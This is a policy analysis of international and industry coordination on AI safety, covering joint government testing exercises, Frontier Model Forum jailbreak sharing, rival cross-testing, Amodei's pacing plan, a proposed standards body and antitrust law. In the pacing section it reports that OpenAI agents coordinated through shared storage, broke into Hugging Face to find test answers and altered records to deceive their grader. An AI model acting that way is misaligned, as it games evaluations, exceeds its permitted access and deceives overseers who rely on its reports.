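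Agents did far worse than chatbots had in the earlier language exercise. The two agent models' best pass rates in any language were about 57 and 35 percent, compared with about 99 percent for the best chatbot result. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. The scoring also mixed safety with competence, because an agent could fail a harmless but vague task by doing something dangerous, refusing outright, or being unable to work its tools.

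The more useful result concerns the AI judges, which evaluators use because people can't read hundreds of thousands of responses. One judge disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent, and for most languages the judges were too lenient. Suppose human reviewers pass 40 of 100 responses, and a judge disagrees with them on 25, passing 20 that they failed and failing 5 that they passed. The judge's pass rate is then 55 percent, which makes the agent look considerably safer than the reviewers found it to be.

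The real disagreement may have been larger, because the human reviewers could see the AI judges' verdicts while they worked and may have deferred to them. Adan and colleagues note that disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of risk. The participants concluded in mid-2025 that AI judges could not yet replace people in assessing agents, though newer models may be better judges.

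In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office let two models use up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) on each task, then doubled the limit to 5 million. The models solved almost no additional tasks. The UK AI Security Institute warned that a low limit could still hide the abilities of better models. That warning was sensible, since higher limits did raise success rates in other British work on hacking tasks, which the Network's later guidance refers evaluators to.

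The institutes also found software faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed. The faults did not necessarily cause the failures, because the models could have solved the tasks another way. But an evaluator who looked only at the final scores would have counted every failure as a lack of ability. That can make a model look less capable than it is, which is a worse error than overestimating it when the test is for dangerous abilities. Singapore's first arithmetic score had also been too low.

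### Why the results do not rank models

None of these exercises shows which AI models are safest. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the language exercise but do not say which results belong to which model, and the account of the agent exercise identifies its models only by letters. In February 2025 the Network warned readers not to treat its results as a sign that any system was "unsafe or appropriate for release".

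The samples were too small to support a ranking anyway. With 158 tasks, a pass rate of 40 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The main results of the language exercise came from one run per language, although the institutes had checked that repeated runs in a few languages gave similar totals.

The models the Network has named were also already public, so joint tests could not have affected the decision to release them. Governments test unreleased models under separate agreements with individual companies. All this fits the theoretical prediction that tests which mainly make results easier to compare will improve evaluators' methods but not change release decisions. It is not strong confirmation, because the institutes designed the exercises to study methods.

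Evaluators' methods improved between exercises. For the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues used two AI judges, where the language exercise used one. They also asked reviewers to record more than a pass or fail, such as whether an agent's reasoning matched its actions, because the earlier exercise showed that simple labels left out too much.

These were changes to the institutes' joint work. A change in how an institute tests models by itself would be a stronger sign of influence, for example if Singapore's institute now compares its code with Britain's before reporting on an unreleased model. The published reports on the exercises do not cover the institutes' individual testing.

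### Who ran the tests

A network can also change practice by teaching more governments to test AI themselves. Adan and colleagues looked for signs of this by recording what each institute had done in each exercise. This gave 29 entries, with ten for the pilot, ten for the language exercise and nine for the agent exercise.

| Institute | Exercises it helped lead | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises it helped design |
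|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it, while Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya's role still grew. Its staff reviewed and analysed Kiswahili responses in the language exercise, and for the agent exercise they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own tools. Adan and colleagues say that contributing in this way does not give an institute the power to decide what to test or the means to repeat the test later.

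National wealth does not fully explain the pattern, since Canada is rich and its role was similar to Kenya's. Having one institute run everything is cheaper and avoids the small differences in set-up that caused confusion in the pilot. But an institute that has never run a test will find it harder to check the lead institute's results or to investigate a danger that matters mainly in its own country.

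Adan and colleagues worked only from public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. An institute with no documented runs may still have run models, or it may have agreed to specialise in something else. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 entries contain no information about what the institute did.

More encouragingly, the same data show that the number of institutes running models rose from three in the pilot to four in the language exercise and six in the agent exercise. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office moved from reviewing other institutes' results to running their own tests. They may have gained this ability mainly through their own hiring and budgets, but the exercises at least gave them a chance to use it alongside more experienced teams.

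Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one part of an exercise, with direct access to the models and computing power. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power on the public record. If it in fact has none, letting it lead part of an exercise would achieve little unless someone also paid for computing power.

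### A new name and no new exercises

The Network published three joint testing exercises in about eight months. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the third to 17 July 2025, when members met in Vancouver. Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise by October 2026. Members may have tested models together without publishing the results, but the most concrete part of the Network's public work had stopped for more than a year.

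In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Ministers also stressed that people must trust AI before they will adopt it. These are reasons to improve measurement, but they don't explain why the members removed the word "safety".

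Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described the decision as part of a wider trend. Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes earlier that year, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that an American group of about 280 organisations later dropped "safety" from its name too. Carvao (2025) argued that the American institute's new name marked a move from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation and speed. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that, although each renaming had its own cause, together they reflect a retreat from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

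The criticism is only partly convincing for the Network. In 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name, it said that the pilot was about methods and was not meant to produce safety results, so the new name describes much of its earlier work quite well. The topics it has chosen since then are better evidence than the name of whether its priorities changed.

American participation has declined. The United States helped lead the pilot, only commented on the hacking analysis in the language exercise, and took no part in the agent exercise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that the Network has weakened and that its coordinating role is increasingly nominal.

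The United States has left the joint tests but still has considerable influence over what the Network recommends. The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting and has written a paper with the British institute on how to analyse the logs of AI tests. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the views members had agreed on reflected many of its own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests.

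*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) calls the Network one of the most tangible policy innovations to come out of the AI summits. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to connect the Network's institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries have a say in what the institutes measure. That would address part of the problem Adan and colleagues found, but it would not give those countries the ability to run the tests themselves.

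### The 2026 guidance

Since the agent exercise, the Network has mainly produced written advice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points of agreement in February 2026. Most are general, such as that evaluators should have a clear purpose and should report their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. Of the questions members had not agreed on, the most important for safety is probably whether a test should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm.

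In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a longer document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can score. Much of its advice would have helped in the earlier exercises. Evaluators should always score answers the same way when they compare models. Whether they should also use identical prompts depends on what they want to know, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. This is the problem behind the three reading scores. Evaluators should also check AI judges' scores against human ones and begin with small trial runs. Reading the logs can reveal faults or show that a model cheated by looking up the answers.

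The Network's most specific advice is to adjust the prompt on 70 to 80 percent of the questions and report results only on the rest. An evaluator who adjusts the prompt to raise the model's score on a set of questions, then reports that score, will overstate how well the model does on new ones. But holding questions back makes the score less precise when there are few to begin with. With 200 questions, the split could leave 50 for the final score, and if the model gets 80 percent of those right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions usually matters more.

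The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, agents, or how a model tends to behave. It also excludes studies of whether AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, which are among the best ways to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The Network had worked on safeguards and agents in 2025, so it left out the subjects in which its members had the most shared experience. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of test results, for which the Network had planned shared approaches in 2024.

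Members may have practical reasons for starting with automated tests, which are the easiest place for a new evaluator to begin. Methods for testing agents are less settled, and members plan to give agents particular attention in further guidance. But so far their written agreement covers the least contentious part of testing, as might be expected from a group that includes governments with very different views on AI risk.

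It is also unclear how much the joint tests shaped the guidance. The guidance states that it draws on members' work, and several of its recommendations match lessons from those tests. But none of the 27 works in its bibliography is a report on a joint test. It builds most visibly on the American draft guidance and repeatedly refers readers to it for more detail.

So far there is no public example of an institute, outside evaluator or developer changing a test because of the guidance. The guidance is less than five months old, so this may reflect how long such changes take. Australia put it online on 24 July 2026 through the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), and Singapore's institute also hosts a copy. Members have also written companion pieces, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators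 test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), which grew out of the San Diego discussions. These publications make the advice easier to find.

Adoption will be hard to trace even if it happens. An evaluator who starts keeping separate questions for the final score could have taken the idea from the American draft or from standard practice in machine learning. Free testing software may spread good methods more effectively than a document, because it can record settings and logs automatically. The Network recommends two such programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, but the institutes were already using both in the pilot, before the Network's launch, so the Network deserves little credit for their existence.

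## What rival companies disclose about working together on safety

AI companies disclose much less about working with rivals than government institutes do about their joint tests. The institutes have published enough for outsiders to see which mistakes they made and how they corrected them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings about attacks and say this has made their models safer, but the Forum's published accounts contain no example. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and by autumn 2026 they and Google were planning a joint standards body, which would require more of them than exchanging warnings.

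### What Forum members tell one another

Meserole (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that the group, which its six members fund, has a policy against lobbying. When the Forum began in July 2023, its founders gave it the job of setting up secure ways to share information about AI risks. Members signed an agreement to do so twenty months later, in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the members' experts and lawyers had spent the past year working out its scope and legal protections. Meanwhile, the Forum took a simpler step, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on hostile users.

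The agreement covers three kinds of information:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Flaws in models | Jailbreaks, or ways to corrupt a model's training data |
| Threats to models | Who is trying to break in, and how |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model can help make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or act on its own |

Companies have a reason to share the first two, since an attack that works on one model often works on others. The third category is more sensitive because it can reveal how far a company's research has advanced. Theory suggests that rivals will share information about flaws more readily than about their progress, and the little that the Forum has published is consistent with this. In its February 2026 update, the Forum says that members shared information in all the categories, but none of its examples concerns a dangerous capability.

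Members may use what they learn only for listed purposes, such as testing models, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents and generating training data to fix a known safety problem. These limits are meant to stop a company from using a rival's warning to improve its own products. They would be hard to enforce, because researchers who learn that a rival's model can do something new can't forget it when planning their own company's next model.

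The Forum's claims about results have become stronger. In February it wrote that the sharing had supported members' efforts to make their models safer. In May it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" in an issue brief on information sharing. Neither document gives the number of warnings members exchanged, describes a safeguard that changed, or mentions any checking by people outside the companies. Felstead also found very few public details about how the exchange works.

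Keeping the attacks secret is reasonable, but the Forum could publish numbers about them without helping attackers. Suppose members shared 200 jailbreaks in a year, and 120 of them worked on another member's model when that member was warned. If only 30 still worked a month later, the recipients would have fixed 90 weaknesses. They might have found some of these on their own, so 90 would be an upper limit on what the sharing achieved, but it would still be much better evidence than a general statement that the sharing helped.

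The Forum has also used the shared information to write guidance on dual-use requests, which are questions about biology or computer security that both defenders and attackers might ask, and to build datasets for testing how models respond. In February it said it would share more about both later in the year. At its founding, the Forum planned an advisory board with members from varied backgrounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. That board might have been able to check the claims in confidence, but the Forum's accounts of the exchange do not mention one.

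Outsiders could also learn about serious problems through regulators. The issue brief recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from legal duties to report incidents, because a company that fears triggering such a duty will tell its rivals less. That is probably true, but this separation also means that six competitors could all know about a near miss while the authorities do not. The nuclear operators' institute, by contrast, told its regulator about serious problems at particular plants.

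Other developers also remain exposed because the warnings circulate among only six companies. Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord but are not members of the Forum. No Chinese developers are members either. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May.

### Copying a rival's model

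In 2026 the companies also shared a more commercial threat from distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a more powerful "teacher". Developers often do this with their own models, but a competitor can also send huge numbers of questions to someone else's model, against its terms of service, and train on the replies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all warned about this within two weeks in February, in documents that Meserole cited to Congress.

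Meserole argued that copying is a safety problem because the copy gains the original model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases it for anyone to download, a criminal can use it without any company monitoring its use. A foreign government could also use copied abilities to attack American infrastructure.

These dangers are real, but copying would hurt the companies even if every copy were harmless. A developer that spends billions of dollars on a model loses customers when a rival sells something similar for much less. So sharing warnings about copying probably serves both safety and profit, and is poor evidence that rivals would cooperate when safety costs them money. The evidence would be stronger if members also warned competitors whose models they would prefer to see fail, or put most of their effort into protecting the abilities that are most dangerous to copy.

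The Forum's category of threats covers unauthorised access to models, so it could include such warnings. Meserole did not tell Congress how many warnings members had exchanged. He asked for clearer guidance on what competition and export law let companies share, and said guidance on copying would be especially valuable, which suggests that legal doubts were limiting the exchange.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

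In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models, then published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests more readily than its Claude models. OpenAI reported that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions, while its own reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes.

A rival's tests are useful mainly if they differ from the developer's own. Suppose a model has 100 faults and its developer finds 80. A rival using equally good but different methods might find 16 of the remaining 20, while one using much the same tests would find hardly any. A rival also has no reason to overlook an embarrassing result, though two companies that expect to test each other again may both be lenient.

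Each company chose its own tests, so the exercise couldn't produce a fair ranking. A more important limit, which Felstead points out, is that the models were already public, so the results could improve only later models. The institutes' joint tests had the same limit. Writing in November 2025, Felstead reports no change resulting from the exercise and no repeat of it. OpenAI and Anthropic showed that rivals can do this sort of work, which may be valuable in itself, but one exercise on released models gives little assurance about the next generation.

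Testing unreleased models would be more useful than testing released ones, but harder to arrange. A competitor with early access might work out when a product will launch or what it will be able to do. An outside evaluator who works with several companies could avoid much of this problem if the companies trusted them with their secrets.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

On 12 September 2026 the head of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow how quickly they make AI more capable, so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He did not propose stopping training altogether. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

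Amodei gave two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had hacked the site Hugging Face in July. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how the agents communicated through shared software storage, broke into the site to look for answers to a test, and then altered their records to deceive the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

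The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

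Anthropic committed to taking the first step alone but did not promise to do the same for the second, which fits its decision seven months earlier to drop its promise to pause alone. Before slowing down, Anthropic would want proof that its rivals were showing restraint, and evaluators inside every company could provide it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea the same day and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

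The evaluators would also have less power than Amodei's comparison with banking implies. Supervisors who work inside banks answer to a regulator that can impose penalties. An evaluator inside Anthropic has access because Anthropic allows it, and the company could withdraw it. Amodei wants governments to require the same access at every frontier developer, which would remove this weakness.

### The proposed standards authority

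The companies' talks began before the essay. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the same day that the three were working on a standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published a proposal for such a body in July.

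Later that month The Information reported the three companies' plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that they had approached two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible leaders. The authority would turn the companies' public promises about safety into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies had not decided whether it should also test models itself.

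According to Stan, follow-up reports said the authority would also set rules for reporting incidents and certify outside auditors, but they did not explain how it would enforce anything. FINRA, the body it is modeled on, can fine stockbrokers or expel them from the industry, and works under a government regulator. The companies had wanted federal oversight too, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

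The planned launch is near, but as of 6 December 2026 neither the companies nor any major news outlet seems to have announced that the authority exists. Until it publishes a standard, nobody can judge whether it would require anything its founders don't already do.

The chief executives of two of the largest AI companies dislike this approach. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and says each company should take responsibility for its own products. Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. Meta's position may help explain why the three companies want a new body when they already have the Forum. Meta's seat on the Forum's board would make it difficult for the Forum to adopt a demanding standard that Meta opposes.

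Both Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord at the end of September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the Accord as a continuation of self-regulation. In Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg spoke approvingly of its several layers of auditing and the need for public confidence. Meta can sign without letting its rivals decide how it tests a model, because under the Accord each company hires its own auditor and writes its own internal standards.

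The Accord also leaves the companies a lot of freedom over timing. It sets a deadline for hiring auditors, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that it sets none for finishing the audits. If each auditor applies standards that its client wrote, six favourable reports could all mean different things. Common specifications would make the reports easier to compare. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a separate project, Appia, that aims to write open specifications for outside assessors.

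### What competition law allows

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically treat some agreements between competitors as illegal, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit production. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Warning a rival about a jailbreak is very different from fixing prices. Felstead thinks that testing one another's models and sharing incident reports are also unlikely to cause serious antitrust problems, and that courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation. The risk rises when rivals exchange future prices, release dates or plans for particular customers. For example, a company could tell a competitor that a certain prompt defeats its safeguards. If the company added that it would delay its next model until March as a result,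 the competitor would also learn that it could postpone a price cut.

An agreement to slow down is even riskier, because releasing fewer or weaker models limits output. Felstead applies the law to four versions of Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposed scheme for pausing development.

| Who decides on the pause | What happens | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company alone | A developer stops when its model fails a safety test, without any agreement | Low |
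| Companies, by contract | All signatories stop when any of their models fails | Considerable; a court might condemn it automatically |
| A shared auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor and stops when told that any model has failed | Uncertain, because one company's failure still halts its rivals |
| Government | A law or regulation requires the pause | None under antitrust law |

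Amodei's three steps carry different risks for the same reason. A company can decide on its own to invite evaluators in. Common safety standards are also fairly low-risk, since American law already applies the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards. But a private agreement between companies to limit the speed of progress would be close to the conduct in the second row of the table. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, but Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Both may be right, if Lehane meant talks about safety methods and Amodei meant limits on progress.

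Federal agencies, state governments and private parties can all bring antitrust cases, and a private plaintiff who wins can normally collect three times the actual damage. A 1993 law on joint research reduces this risk by letting companies that notify the authorities of a qualifying joint venture limit any damages to the actual loss. But the law excludes agreements that restrict marketing or distribution, so it probably would not protect a joint pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and are open to review.

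The companies could get antitrust protection for sharing information more easily because a 2015 law already exempts exchanges about cyber threats. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a comparable exemption for AI companies, covering loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal reported in mid-September that Congress had added the proposal to an annual defence bill, but that any AI proposal had little chance of passing before the end of the year.

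The competition agencies could also act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines, in force since 2000, on how they would judge joint projects between competitors. They could quickly issue new guidelines that mention AI safety, and the Justice Department can review a particular plan if the companies ask. Neither step would prevent a private lawsuit, and a new administration could change the policy.

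An exemption like the one Banks and Schiff proposed would mostly make the Forum's existing work legally safer and perhaps faster. It would not legalise an agreement to slow down. It would also help test how much the law has been holding companies back. If fear of lawsuits is the main obstacle, members should share much more once they have protection. Outsiders could see the difference only if the Forum started publishing counts of what members share.

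### Safety or entrenchment

Critics on both the left and the right suspect that the companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative argues that slowing down would create a cartel, with rules that only rich, established companies could afford to follow. It adds that open models, which anyone can download and modify, may be the biggest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

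Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors in September and preparing to go public. A leading company gains from a coordinated slowdown because its rivals have less chance to catch up. Amodei presents this as a benefit, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

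That explains Anthropic's interest better than it explains its rivals' support. If the plan only protected Anthropic's lead, Altman and Musk would have had reason to oppose it. They might still favour it if they expected all the established companies to gain at the expense of newcomers, so their support does not prove good intentions.

Amodei responds to the cartel charge by arguing that government should set the rules. He thinks regulating every American frontier developer would be the most effective way to slow progress, because regulation would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. Rules limited to the most capable models would exempt most small companies, but they would apply to a newcomer just as it became a serious competitor, so the cost of compliance matters. Lehane defended cooperation by comparing it with the airline industry, where competitors have long helped one another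 with safety.

The critics' objections apply most strongly to a private body in which the leading companies write the standards, certify the auditors and decide who may join. They apply less to sharing jailbreaks, because a newcomer loses little when established companies fix their own safeguards, especially if the newcomer gets the same warnings. A standards body could answer some of the criticism by publishing its rules, letting smaller developers and outsiders vote, and basing its requirements on what a model can do instead of what its developer can afford.

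Critics have also questioned the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative notes that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, says it takes no money from AI companies. But METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Personal ties do not show that an evaluator's findings are wrong, but a firm that earns about $200 million a year from a client has an obvious reason to please that client. This conflict of interest would be smaller if all developers paid into a shared fund and someone other than the developers chose the evaluators.

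### Whether staff can speak to evaluators

Evaluators with access to a company's offices and systems still depend on employees to tell them which records to look at and what they mean. In October 2026, less than a month after Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, raising doubts about how freely employees can give that help.

OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers it dismissed, had committed a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking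 to METR was part of his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The public record doesn't show which account is right. A company can have good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator, but it could also use such rules to get rid of critics. Either way, other employees can become more cautious, because if they can't tell what they're allowed to share, the safest choice is to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

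That would weaken the first step of Amodei's plan. The other steps depend on it because companies will not slow down together unless they can believe what evaluators report about their rivals. A written rule could help, for example by letting staff tell an approved evaluator anything relevant to safety, requiring the evaluator to protect trade secrets, and giving someone outside the company the final say in disputes. Evaluators could then report how often a company had refused them information, one of the few facts about cooperation between rivals that would not come from the companies themselves.

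## Expert reports, researcher networks and unofficial dialogues

Researchers at rival companies and in rival countries also coordinate directly, through nonbinding reports, declarations and papers. These texts clearly influence one another, but their effect on governments and companies is harder to find. Companies have acted most visibly on a joint appeal to keep AI models' written reasoning open to monitoring, although they had started that work before the appeal.

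### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to give policymakers a common account of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

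A team of about 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, then the advisory panel, senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society comment on the combined draft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that the writers decide which comments to accept, so a government can object to a sentence but cannot remove it.

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives governments more control by letting them edit its summary for policymakers line by line, though the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. Once governments have endorsed the summary, they are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). Bengio's writers can work faster and more independently, but no government has to stand by what they publish.

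The AI report also makes no policy recommendations. That probably makes it easier for governments as different as China's and Britain's to nominate experts, but it also means there are no recommendations against which to check what governments did. The United States is not among the 29 nominating countries. The 18 industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese developer.

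A yearly report on AI also goes out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition states that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the half-hour figure would be too low by a factor of three to eight by the time the next annual edition came out. Bengio's team now publishes updates between editions.

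### Who uses it

The best-documented users of the International AI Safety Report are other expert groups. The Singapore Consensus, for example, draws its research proposals partly from the report and has a similar structure. The UN panel says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", the same phrase Bengio's team uses for the choice between acting before the evidence is in and waiting until it may be too late.

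The report is also indirectly linked to a law. In 2025 a group of experts advising California's governor cited it in a study of frontier AI, and legislators referred to that group in SB 53, the state law that requires safety frameworks. But the group cited many other sources, and companies had been publishing frameworks since 2023. The citation shows that the advisers knew of the report, but it is weak evidence of whether SB 53 would have been different without it.

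Comparing drafts would be a better test of the report's influence. If a ministry's draft guidance relied on testing before release, and the final version added monitoring after release and cited the report's finding that models can recognise tests, the report would probably have contributed to the change. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said he did not expect treaties at the New Delhi summit but thought such events helped countries coordinate informally.

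### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly appointed a second, broader panel in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, while China and Russia voted in favour. Two of the panel's 40 members are American and two are Chinese, but all 40 serve as individuals. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

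The UN panel covers subjects such as children's rights, jobs and agriculture as well as dangerous AI models. Partly to complement the UN's work, Bengio's team narrowed its report to risks from the most capable models and dropped topics such as copyright and environmental damage. Coordination clearly changed what people did in this case, but those people were writing reports rather than building AI.

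Ressa said the UN panel required broad scientific agreement before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement protects the panel from accusations of alarmism but can hide disagreement. Suppose 25 of the 40 members put the chance of some disaster at 1 percent and the other 15 put it at 20 percent. All of them could agree that the chance is at least 1 percent, but a policymaker who read only that would not know that more than a third of the panel put it at 20 percent.

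Critics have made a similar complaint about the IPCC. Bommasani notes that the IPCC's search for consensus may have led it to play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. The UN panel's preliminary report does warn that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But the panel states that no member has to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell how many members agree with that warning. Publishing the range of members' estimates would solve much of this problem.

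### A role for NeurIPS

Before the UN panel existed, Bommasani argued that no institution was working out what AI experts agree on. He distinguishes this task from producing evidence and from summarising it, which in his view Bengio's report does well. He proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, lead the work because scientists respect it and can join easily. He thought the AI summits were too political.

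He would ask the conference, among other things, how to decide which models a law should cover. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Some researchers support such thresholds, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures. A conference could at least establish what the researchers disagree about.

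Bommasani suggests testing the idea cheaply through a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after. The surveys would be especially useful because they could show whether the debates change anyone's mind. However, NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani answers that it can manage conflicts of interest as it does in peer review, but this is not fully convincing, because a reviewer can step aside from one paper, while most of the field has some stake in how governments regulate AI. People who know how to train models are also not necessarily experts on pathogens or law.

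### Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest AI counterpart to the small US-Soviet study group that grew out of Pugwash. Bengio founded them in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The dialogues have since taken place in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

In Beijing in March 2024, the participants called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power, deceive their creators, or help build weapons of mass destruction. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records that they presented these "red lines" the next day to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, and to chief executives including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. Despite this direct access to its founder, 01.AI later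 signed the Seoul commitments but never published the safety framework it promised, which was the least demanding part of the commitment.

The events that followed that September's Venice meeting were more promising. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called on states to encourage AI safety institutes, and five months later China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other countries' institutes. Yao is one of the association's leading experts.

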